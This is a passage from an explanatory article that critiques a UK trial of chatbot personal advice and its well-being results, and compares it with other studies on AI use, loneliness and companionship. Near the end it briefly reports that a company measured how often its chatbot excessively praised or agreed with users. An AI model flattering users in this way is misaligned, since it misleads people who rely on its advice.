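| **Well-being score** | | **−0.48** | **−0.26** | **−0.47** |
| **Change from before** | | | **+0.22** | **+0.01** |

Her first score is 0.5 × (−0.4) − 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.48. Her score rises by 0.22 after the conversation, but almost all of that gain is gone by the follow-up. The researchers calculated the change from each person's first score to each of their two later scores, then compared the average changes in the advice group and the hobby group.

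The researchers calculated the weights from the answers people gave before the conversation and used the same weights at all three time points. If the weights had varied, a person's score could have changed even when their answers stayed the same.

Luettgau and colleagues chose to use a single score. They instructed the software to extract one factor, which accounted for 27.3% of the variation in people's answers. The rest came from differences that one number can't represent, such as the difference between someone who is lonely but sleeps well and someone with good friends and insomnia. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports another trial of conversations with AI, in which the researchers combined depression, anxiety and well-being into a score for emotional health, and loneliness and social connectedness into a separate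 score for social health.

Using a single well-being score does have an advantage, because the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. With ten questionnaires and two time points, they could otherwise have made 20 comparisons and highlighted whichever looked best.

### A smaller rise, then back to the start

Well-being rose after the conversation, but less in the advice group than in the hobby group. By the follow-up, both groups had returned to about their starting level.

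The first version of the paper could easily give readers a different impression. In the abstract, Luettgau and colleagues write that personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being", and in the results that it initially made people feel worse. In the discussion, however, they write that conversations "temporarily boosted well-being". These statements are compatible only if "reduced" means "reduced compared with the hobby group". The researchers plotted each group's scores over time, but the numbers in their text are differences between the groups, so readers can't tell from them whether either group's well-being rose or fell.

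The accounts of the August 2026 version support this reading. According to ぱふぅ家のホームページ, well-being rose temporarily after both kinds of conversation, and 山下 writes that the advice group's well-being "stayed at a lower level" than the hobby group's just after the chat. "Raised well-being by less than a chat about hobbies" would have been a better summary than "reduced".

The first version has these differences between the groups:

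| | Advice group's change minus hobby group's change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the conversation | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| At the follow-up | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

The immediate difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. It is also unsurprising, since talking about a stalled career for 20 minutes can leave a person in a worse mood than talking about fishing, even if the career conversation is useful.

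The researchers' statistical model had separate averages for people who followed the advice and people who didn't. If they gave those averages equal weight when comparing the trial groups, as is common with such models, non-followers counted for more than their real share. Weighting the averages by the actual numbers of followers and non-followers would leave the immediate difference at −0.09 and change the follow-up difference to about −0.01, so the conclusion would be the same.

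Neither Japanese account gives effect sizes for the August 2026 version. But if a ninth of its 6,474 participants were again in the hobby group, the interval at the follow-up would be about 0.07 wide instead of 0.11, so the larger sample should rule out smaller differences than the first version did.

### How small a benefit the trial could rule out

Luettgau and colleagues don't state the unit for the difference of −0.02, but the published numbers are consistent with standard deviations, the usual unit. People's scores at different time points had correlations of at least 0.89. If the scores had a standard deviation of 1, individual changes between time points would therefore have a standard deviation of at most 0.47. The width of the intervals implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 for these changes, which is within that limit.

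Measured in standard deviations, the interval at the follow-up runs from a loss of 0.07 to a gain of 0.04. A gain of 0.04 would move someone in the middle of 100 people ranked by well-being up by less than two places. Researchers often call even an effect of 0.2 "small". So if discussing a problem raised average well-being more than discussing a hobby did, the extra gain was probably far too small for most people to notice.

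This is much stronger than just failing to find a difference. A small trial might have produced an interval from −0.4 to 0.4, which would not have ruled out a large benefit from chatbot advice.

However, the interval applies to the average person's general well-being, so it does not rule out real benefits to a minority of people or to particular aspects of well-being. Suppose the advice raised well-being by half a standard deviation for one person in 20 and did nothing for anyone else. Those people, 50,000 in every million users, would be noticeably better off, but the average would rise by only 0.025 standard deviations, which is inside the interval.

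A benefit in one area of life could also be too small to detect in the overall score. If all 90 questions counted about equally, an improvement of half a standard deviation on each of the four sleep questions would raise the score by only about 0.04. That improvement would be a good result for a 20-minute conversation, but the trial could barely have ruled it out even if everyone in the advice group had slept that much better, and only some of them discussed their sleep. It would have been useful to compare the two groups' sleep scores among people who had reported sleeping badly, or their job satisfaction among people who were unhappy at work.

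The score was also very stable, as the high correlations show. People who were doing well or badly before the conversation were mostly still doing so weeks later. One conversation probably couldn't have changed the score much, whatever its topic. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* similarly found that a single conversation with an AI had no effect on emotional or social health, even when the topic was emotional.

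In the same work, people who had repeated emotional conversations over a month had relatively worse emotional health at the end, so the UK result may not hold for someone who consults a chatbot every evening. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or many, so the difference between single and repeated use is less certain than the effects within each part of the study.

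### People who followed the advice

Advice can't help people who ignore it, and about a quarter of the advice group reported not following any, which might have lowered the group's average. Luettgau and colleagues therefore compared followers with non-followers. The table gives the change in followers' well-being minus the change for non-followers in the same group, with 95% intervals in brackets. Positive values favour followers.

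| | Just after the conversation | At the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Advice group | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Hobby group | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

People who followed the advice did better than those who didn't in both groups, and the gap was, if anything, larger among people who had talked about hobbies. 山下 reports the same pattern for the August 2026 version. The hobby group was small, so its numbers are imprecise. By a rough calculation, the benefit associated with following advice could be anywhere from 0.06 smaller to 0.18 larger for hobby advice than for advice on a problem.

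Followers could also have done better than non-followers without ending up much happier than they began. If the advice group's average had returned exactly to its starting level, a gap of 0.11 would put followers about 0.03 above their own starting level and non-followers about 0.08 below theirs, so most of the gap would come from the non-followers' decline.

There are several ways to explain why followers did better:

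- **Acting on advice helps.** A man in the hobby group feels better because he joined the walking club that the chatbot suggested. On this view, doing something new is good for people, and it matters little whether it solves a problem.
- **Motivated people both act and improve.** They would have felt better even without the chatbot.
- **Feeling better comes first.** A person whose back stops hurting has more energy to follow advice. Someone whose month goes badly for unrelated reasons does nothing and reports feeling worse.
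- **Some people give the answers they think the researchers want.** They report following the advice and also report feeling better.

Luettgau and colleagues discuss all of these except the possibility that feeling better comes first. The last explanation would produce the pattern in the table only if people's answers became more positive after the conversation, for example because they assumed the chatbot was supposed to help them. Someone who answers every questionnaire cheerfully would have a high score at all three time points, and subtracting the first score from the later ones would cancel this out.

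The table's first column of results shows that, right after the conversation, people who later followed the advice had already gained more than those who didn't. They hadn't yet had a chance to act on the advice, so following it can't have caused this early gap. The gap was 0.05 of the eventual 0.11 in the advice group and 0.13 of the eventual 0.17 in the hobby group.

So something else must explain at least part of the gap. People who enjoyed the conversation may have felt better straight away and also been more inclined to try what the chatbot suggested. The gap widened afterwards, by 0.06 in the advice group and 0.04 in the hobby group, and acting on the advice may have contributed. But action may not explain the whole increase, because motivation, good luck and a wish to please could all have kept affecting the gap over the following weeks.

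We can't tell from the trial whether acting on a chatbot's personal advice does people a little good, even though the hobby group did equally well. If following advice caused the whole gain of 0.11, the advice group's average well-being would be only about 0.02 higher than the hobby group's (0.16 × 0.11), because the advice group had about 16 more followers per 100 people. The interval for the difference between the groups includes that value. The trial does suggest that any such benefit isn't specific to advice on health, careers or relationships.

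### Whether people thought the advice had helped

At the follow-up, the researchers also asked people directly, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" Participants answered on a five-point scale, and the average rating was about the same in the group that had discussed topics such as their marriage or insomnia as in the group that had discussed topics such as gardening.

Followers gave ratings about one point higher than non-followers. This difference was almost identical in the advice group (1.00) and the hobby group (0.98).

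The wording of the question probably explains much of the gap of one point out of five between followers and non-followers, which looks large next to the well-being difference of 0.11. "The advice you followed" makes no sense to someone who followed none. Tom might choose the middle of the scale because he has nothing to rate, or a low number because nothing made him feel better. Either answer would pull down the non-followers' average, even if the followers got very little from the advice.

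People also tend to credit advice with whatever happened next. If Anna gets a promotion that her manager had already planned, she may well thank the chatbot for suggesting the meeting. The well-being score is less open to this mistake because most of its questions are not about the chatbot.

Few participants chose the two lowest points on the scale, which Luettgau and colleagues mention only because they suspect it caused trouble with a statistical model. It also means that hardly anyone strongly felt the advice had failed to help, even though average well-being had returned to about its starting level. A company that judged its chatbot by asking users whether they felt helped would see good ratings from people who were, on average, no better off.

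### People who got worse

An average near zero could also hide serious harm to a few people, so the researchers checked for it with two questionnaires, one for depression and one for anxiety. Each has two questions, scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 6. Doctors use a total of 3 or more as a sign that someone may need a proper assessment, not as a diagnosis.

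Luettgau and colleagues counted two kinds of deterioration between the first session and the follow-up. A person crossed the clinical threshold if their total score rose from below 3 to 3 or more. A person reliably deteriorated if their total rose by at least two points from any starting score. Three invented depression scores show why the researchers needed both measures.

| | Before | Follow-up | Crossed the threshold? | Reliably deteriorated? |
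|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Tom | 3 | 5 | No, already above it | Yes |
| Priya | 1 | 3 | Yes | Yes |

Anna's change could be trivial. Changing one answer, from feeling down on "several days" before the conversation to "more than half the days" at the follow-up, would take her over the threshold. Tom got worse by more, but a count of threshold crossings would not include him.

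About 6% to 8% of participants in each condition deteriorated on these measures, and the researchers found no difference between conditions. ぱふぅ家のホームページ also reports no evidence of a widespread decline in well-being in the August 2026 version.

Over any two or three weeks, some people lose a job, fall ill or sleep badly, while others feel better, and answers to a two-question scale vary from day to day. The 6% to 8% is therefore not an estimate of how many people the chatbot harmed. If discussing a problem with the chatbot had pushed many people into depression or anxiety, the rate should have been higher in the advice group than in the hobby group.

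But this comparison is much less precise than the one for average well-being. Seven per cent of the roughly 240 people in the hobby group at follow-up is about 17 people, so the true rate in the advice group could have been three percentage points higher without the researchers being able to tell. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, deterioration in three extra people in every 100 would be a serious harm. The trial makes a large increase in deterioration unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

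The two measures also couldn't have detected harm to people who already had severe depression. Anyone who scored 5 or 6 before the conversation was above the threshold, so they couldn't cross it, and they couldn't get worse by two points because the scale stops at 6.

Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that averages can hide benefits as well as harms, but they tested only whether deterioration differed between conditions. They did plot how many people moved from above the threshold to below it, and formally comparing those numbers would have been just as informative. Hidden effects could also show up as a wider spread of individual changes in well-being in the advice group. If the advice helped some people a lot and hurt others, the average might stay the same while the spread increased. The researchers' statistical model for well-being assumed the same spread in both groups, so it could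 not have revealed this.

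## What a comparison with hobby conversations leaves open

Every well-being result so far compares one chatbot conversation with another, because Luettgau and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of discussing a problem from the improvement any friendly chat might bring.

Anna's well-being at the follow-up depends on whatever else happened to her in those weeks, on spending 20 minutes with an attentive chatbot, and on having discussed her missed promotion. On average, the first two influences also applied to people in the hobby group, but the third did not. Subtracting the hobby group's change in well-being from the advice group's leaves the effect of bringing a problem, mixed with the effects of the different prompts and the extra advice.

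The trial therefore gives a good answer to the narrow question of whether people who are going to spend 20 minutes with a chatbot anyway will feel better weeks later if they discuss a problem instead of a hobby. Hardly anyone faces that choice. A person lying awake over a quarrel at work can ask a chatbot, call a friend, write down the options or try to sleep, and the trial included only the first of these.

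### Nobody went without AI

Luettgau and colleagues also make a broader claim, that the conversations "produced no sustained psychological benefits." Random assignment doesn't support this claim. It rests on both groups having returned to about their starting level, so it assumes that their well-being would have stayed level without any conversation. Both kinds of conversation may instead have offset a decline that July from other causes, or limited a rise, and the difference between the groups would still be close to zero.

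People's feelings can change a lot during a study without any help from an AI. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, a well-being app, among university students. Loneliness fell over the semester in both the app group and the control group, presumably because students were making friends. It fell faster in the app group, and that group's positive feelings, such as calm, also held up better. Without the control group, the researchers might have credited the app with the whole fall in loneliness.

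The Flourish result is also a reason not to dismiss AI support in general. But Flourish is a purpose-built product that students could use for months, so its success is weak evidence about the effects of one chat with GPT-4o.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment that comes closer to the missing group, although the researchers took AI away from people who already used it. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. All of the participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to stop for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT any messages, including from their phones.

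The one-day group was the control. Because its members also had to give up AI briefly, the two groups' expectations should have been more alike than if the control group had carried on as usual.

The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the control group, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a difference unlikely to arise by chance.

| Outcome | During the two weeks | Two weeks after they ended |
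|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10* | −0.16* |
| Support from other people | 0.10* | not measured |
| Frequency of in-person contact | 0.18* | not measured |
| Emotional state | no clear difference | 0.08 |
| Psychological well-being | no clear difference | 0.07 |
| Feeling competent | no clear difference | 0.18* |
| Feeling free to make their own choices | no clear difference | 0.18* |

Giving up AI made people slightly less lonely, and they saw more of other people. In written answers at the end, 7.7% of the 14-day group said they had turned to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. Others said they had more free time or paid more attention in conversation. About 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

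The loneliness result is plausible, but uneven dropout makes it less certain. About 26% of the control group missed the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. For dropout to explain the whole effect, the extra people who left the control group would need to have become less lonely by roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation more than those who stayed, which is a lot in two weeks. But a much smaller difference could make the effect hard to distinguish from chance, because the 95% interval implied by the published p-value ends close to zero (about −0.19 to −0.01). Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for the uneven dropout.

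The lasting effect is harder to explain. After the two weeks, everyone was free to use AI again. The 14-day group reported using it less than the control group did, but usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no clear difference. People may have got back into the habit of asking a colleague, or those who had been paid to give up AI may have been more inclined to say that they had cut down and felt better for it.

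The result most relevant to the UK trial is that general well-being did not clearly change. This fits the trial's own finding but is much less precise. By the same kind of calculation, giving up AI could have changed well-being two weeks later by between −0.06 and 0.19. The top of that range is several times larger than any benefit the UK trial did not rule out, though the two studies used different questionnaires.

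The experiment also wasn't about advice on personal problems. About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. But the experiment does point to a possible harm that the UK trial could not have detected. If people who ask a chatbot stop asking their friends, they may lose contact with those friends over months. A single paid 20-minute conversation is unlikely to replace a friend, whichever group a participant is in.

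### Other people and private reflection

The comparison also leaves open whether a person would have done better than the chatbot. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) studied 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year, chatted with an AI companion called Sam or wrote a brief journal entry. The researchers had designed Sam to be consistently supportive, using principles from research on relationships.

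Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, according to *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a summary from the University of British Columbia, where the lead author worked. Students in the journal group wrote just one sentence a day, so the chatbot did no better than a minimal activity. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by around 9% among the texting students. The SmarterArticles blog post *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) gives a figure of about 2% for the chatbot group.

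SmarterArticles adds that the chatbot lifted students' mood in the short term, much as both kinds of conversation did in the UK trial. It also expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of warmth doesn't explain the result. One suggestion is that students benefited from giving support as well as receiving it, since they offered more to a human partner. This seems reasonable, but the researchers did not randomly assign how much support anyone gave. A fellow student is also someone to sit next to in a lecture, which would help with loneliness whatever the messages were like.

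Li and colleagues tested the effect of company, not advice. A random first-year student might relieve loneliness but give terrible guidance on insomnia or debt. Still, the result makes it risky to conclude from the UK trial that talking about a problem does no good. The trial found no extra benefit from talking about it to a chatbot, but another listener might have had a different effect.

One sentence a day is also a weak test of private reflection. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a more demanding test, a randomised trial by Soh and colleagues on career plans. Participants did career reflection exercises for four days, either in conversation with GPT-4o or on a journaling page without a chatbot. The researchers first ran the trial with college and university students, then revised it and ran it with a larger sample from Prolific.

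People who reflected with the chatbot ended the programme less committed to their career plans than people who wrote alone. This could be good or bad for them. Anna might be glad to find out before taking the promotion that she didn't want it, but if her plan was good and she lost confidence in it, the journal would have been better for her. Either way, the chatbot seems to have affected how people thought about a real decision, and an average well-being score would not necessarily show that.

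The UK researchers could have added both comparisons without making the trial much larger. A group that wrote about its problems for 20 minutes would have cost no more than the hobby group. Human advisers are expensive, but 20-minute conversations with 256 people would take only about 85 hours in total. Half the advisers could have been professionals and half ordinary volunteers, because the realistic alternative to a chatbot is often a friend with no training.

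### A single conversation

People who rely on a chatbot for advice presumably go back to it. Repeated conversations could help where a single one doesn't, since the chatbot could ask how a meeting with a manager went and suggest what to try next. They could also do harm that builds up over time, for example if someone went over the same grievance every night.

The AI Security Institute also studied repeated conversations in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Some participants had one session with a chatbot and others had 20 over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss either political topics or emotional ones, which again covered health, careers and relationships.

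They also varied how strongly the chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user, using a steering vector. This is a pattern of activity inside a language model that corresponds to a particular kind of behaviour. Adding the pattern while the model writes strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. A multiplier, λ, sets how much of the pattern is added or subtracted. The chatbot sought a relationship when λ was above zero and avoided one when it was below.

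Unlike a written instruction to "be friendly", this method lets researchers adjust the strength of the behaviour in steps, like the dose of a drug. They could then test whether strengthening the behaviour always increased its effect, or whether the effect levelled off or reversed.

Emotional health was worse after a month of emotional conversations than after political ones with the same kind of chatbot. This is the best available reason to doubt that more sessions would have turned the UK result positive. But the difference may have arisen because talking about feelings every day made people feel worse, or because the political conversations made them feel better. As in the advice trial, a group without any chatbot would be needed to distinguish between these explanations.

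Longer trials also lose more people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a study in which researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned some participants personal topics and others practical tasks, a contrast much like the one in the UK trial. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. If those who found the daily conversations upsetting or pointless left early, the results would make the habit look better than it is. The UK trial lost far fewer people, partly because participants had so little to do.

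The evidence over still longer periods comes from observing people who chose for themselves how to use chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, twice, about a year apart. Using chatbots for companionship predicted lower well-being, and reduced contact with other people seemed to explain some of the link. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people dropped out.

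It is also unclear what causes what. A divorce, for example, might make someone unhappy, cut them off from friends and lead them to use a companion chatbot. And people who spend their evenings talking to a companion chatbot are not typical of those who ask an AI for help with a pay negotiation.

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use*, published on 2 December 2026, examines more ordinary use of Claude, the company's chatbot. It reports that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their well-being than how much they used it. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to records of what they had done. Participants rated their satisfaction with life, their relationships, how capable they felt and how well they knew themselves.

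The amount of time people spent on Claude was almost unrelated to their well-being, but people who used it deliberately tended to be doing better. Young adults reported the largest drop in how capable they felt.

Advice to use chatbots with a clear purpose may be sensible, but the study can't show that it works, because nobody randomly assigned people to use Claude that way. People whose lives are in order may find it easier to do most things deliberately, including asking a chatbot for help. Depression may also lead people to drift into long conversations.

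The study's source also matters, because Anthropic sells access to a chatbot and so has an interest in finding that heavy use is harmless. The usage records make the study better than one based on people's guesses about their screen time, and the result for young adults is unfavourable to the company. But Anthropic chose the questions and the analysis, and fewer than three in ten of the original participants took part in September.

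The finding about time has some independent support. In the abstention experiment by Zhao and colleagues, daily time spent on AI made no difference to how much people benefited from giving it up, but loneliness fell more among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Minutes per day may therefore be a poor measure of how far a chatbot has taken the place of other people, since someone who now takes every awkward question to ChatGPT might spend only ten minutes a day on it.

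### A general score after three weeks

The breadth of the well-being score and the short wait before the follow-up could both hide useful advice.

A problem can matter a lot to a person without much affecting a well-being score like this one. If a chatbot helps Tom word a difficult email to his landlord and he gets his deposit back, the advice has worked. But his score may barely change, since none of the questions concerned his landlord and he may still be sleeping badly because of his knee.

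In the abstention experiment, loneliness fell while general well-being showed no clear change. The Flourish app seems to have affected mainly positive feelings, with less evidence that it reduced depression, anxiety or anger. Researchers in both experiments might have missed these effects if they had collected only one broad score.

One early measurement also isn't enough, because advice can take time to have an effect. Anna may ask for her meeting within a week, but her company might decide on promotions only in spring. Advice to retrain or save money takes even longer. In the abstention experiment, people felt more competent and independent than the control group only two weeks after the two-week abstention ended, though that might be a chance finding.

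Good advice can lower well-being at first. Someone who leaves an unhappy relationship may be miserable after three weeks and relieved after a year. A person who sees a doctor about a lump may spend the three weeks waiting anxiously for results. Both would count against the chatbot on the trial's measure. Bad advice can also look good at the follow-up, for example if someone quits a dull job on a chatbot's advice and feels better at three weeks but later runs out of money.

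A longer follow-up alone wouldn't solve this. If the advice eventually solved a problem for only a minority of people, the average could still rise too little to detect by asking the same number of people the same questions a year later.

It would have been better to repeat the trial's opening questions about health, careers and relationships at the follow-up and again after six months. The answers would have shown whether the advice group's problems had eased more than the hobby group's. The comparison would have been fair because everyone answered those questions before being randomly assigned to a group.

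None of this is evidence that the advice solved people's problems. The closest measure was a question about whether the advice had made people feel better, and the average rating was about the same in both groups. A general measure of well-being after a few weeks is a reasonable test for the many users who go to a chatbot hoping to feel better soon, but a poor one for someone who wants to get out of debt.

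### Newer models

All three models the researchers tested now have stronger successors. A sceptic could therefore dismiss the trial as a study of old technology, as often happens to AI research by the time it is published.

The August 2026 version makes that harder. Its models come from three companies and span 18 months of rapid progress, yet ぱふぅ家のホームページ reports no lasting advantage for any of them. If better models made users noticeably happier, some sign of it should have appeared over that period.

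But three models are a small sample, and the comparison between them is imprecise. If each had its own hobby group of about 240 people, the researchers could have missed a difference between two models of up to about 0.08 standard deviations. The conversations were also the same length and used similar prompts. The models' similar results may therefore reflect what 20 minutes of chat can do with any model, and a newer model might do better if it could check on Anna every week.

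A stronger model doesn't necessarily give better advice, either. The experts in *When AI Gives Advice* mostly preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5, and in the Oxford-led medical trial, much of the models' medical knowledge never reached their users.

Companies are also changing how their models give personal advice. Anthropic analysed a random sample of a million conversations with Claude and found that roughly 6% were requests for personal guidance. It measured how often Claude excessively praised or agreed with users on different topics, and used the results in training two later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. A model that flatters people less might give Anna better advice about her manager but leave her in a worse mood right after the conversation, which the UK trial would have recorded as a loss.

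The institute could test this by randomly assigning people to GPT-4o or a current model during the same weeks. That would be a fairer comparison than the one between its first three models, but it would have to happen while researchers can still use GPT-4o.
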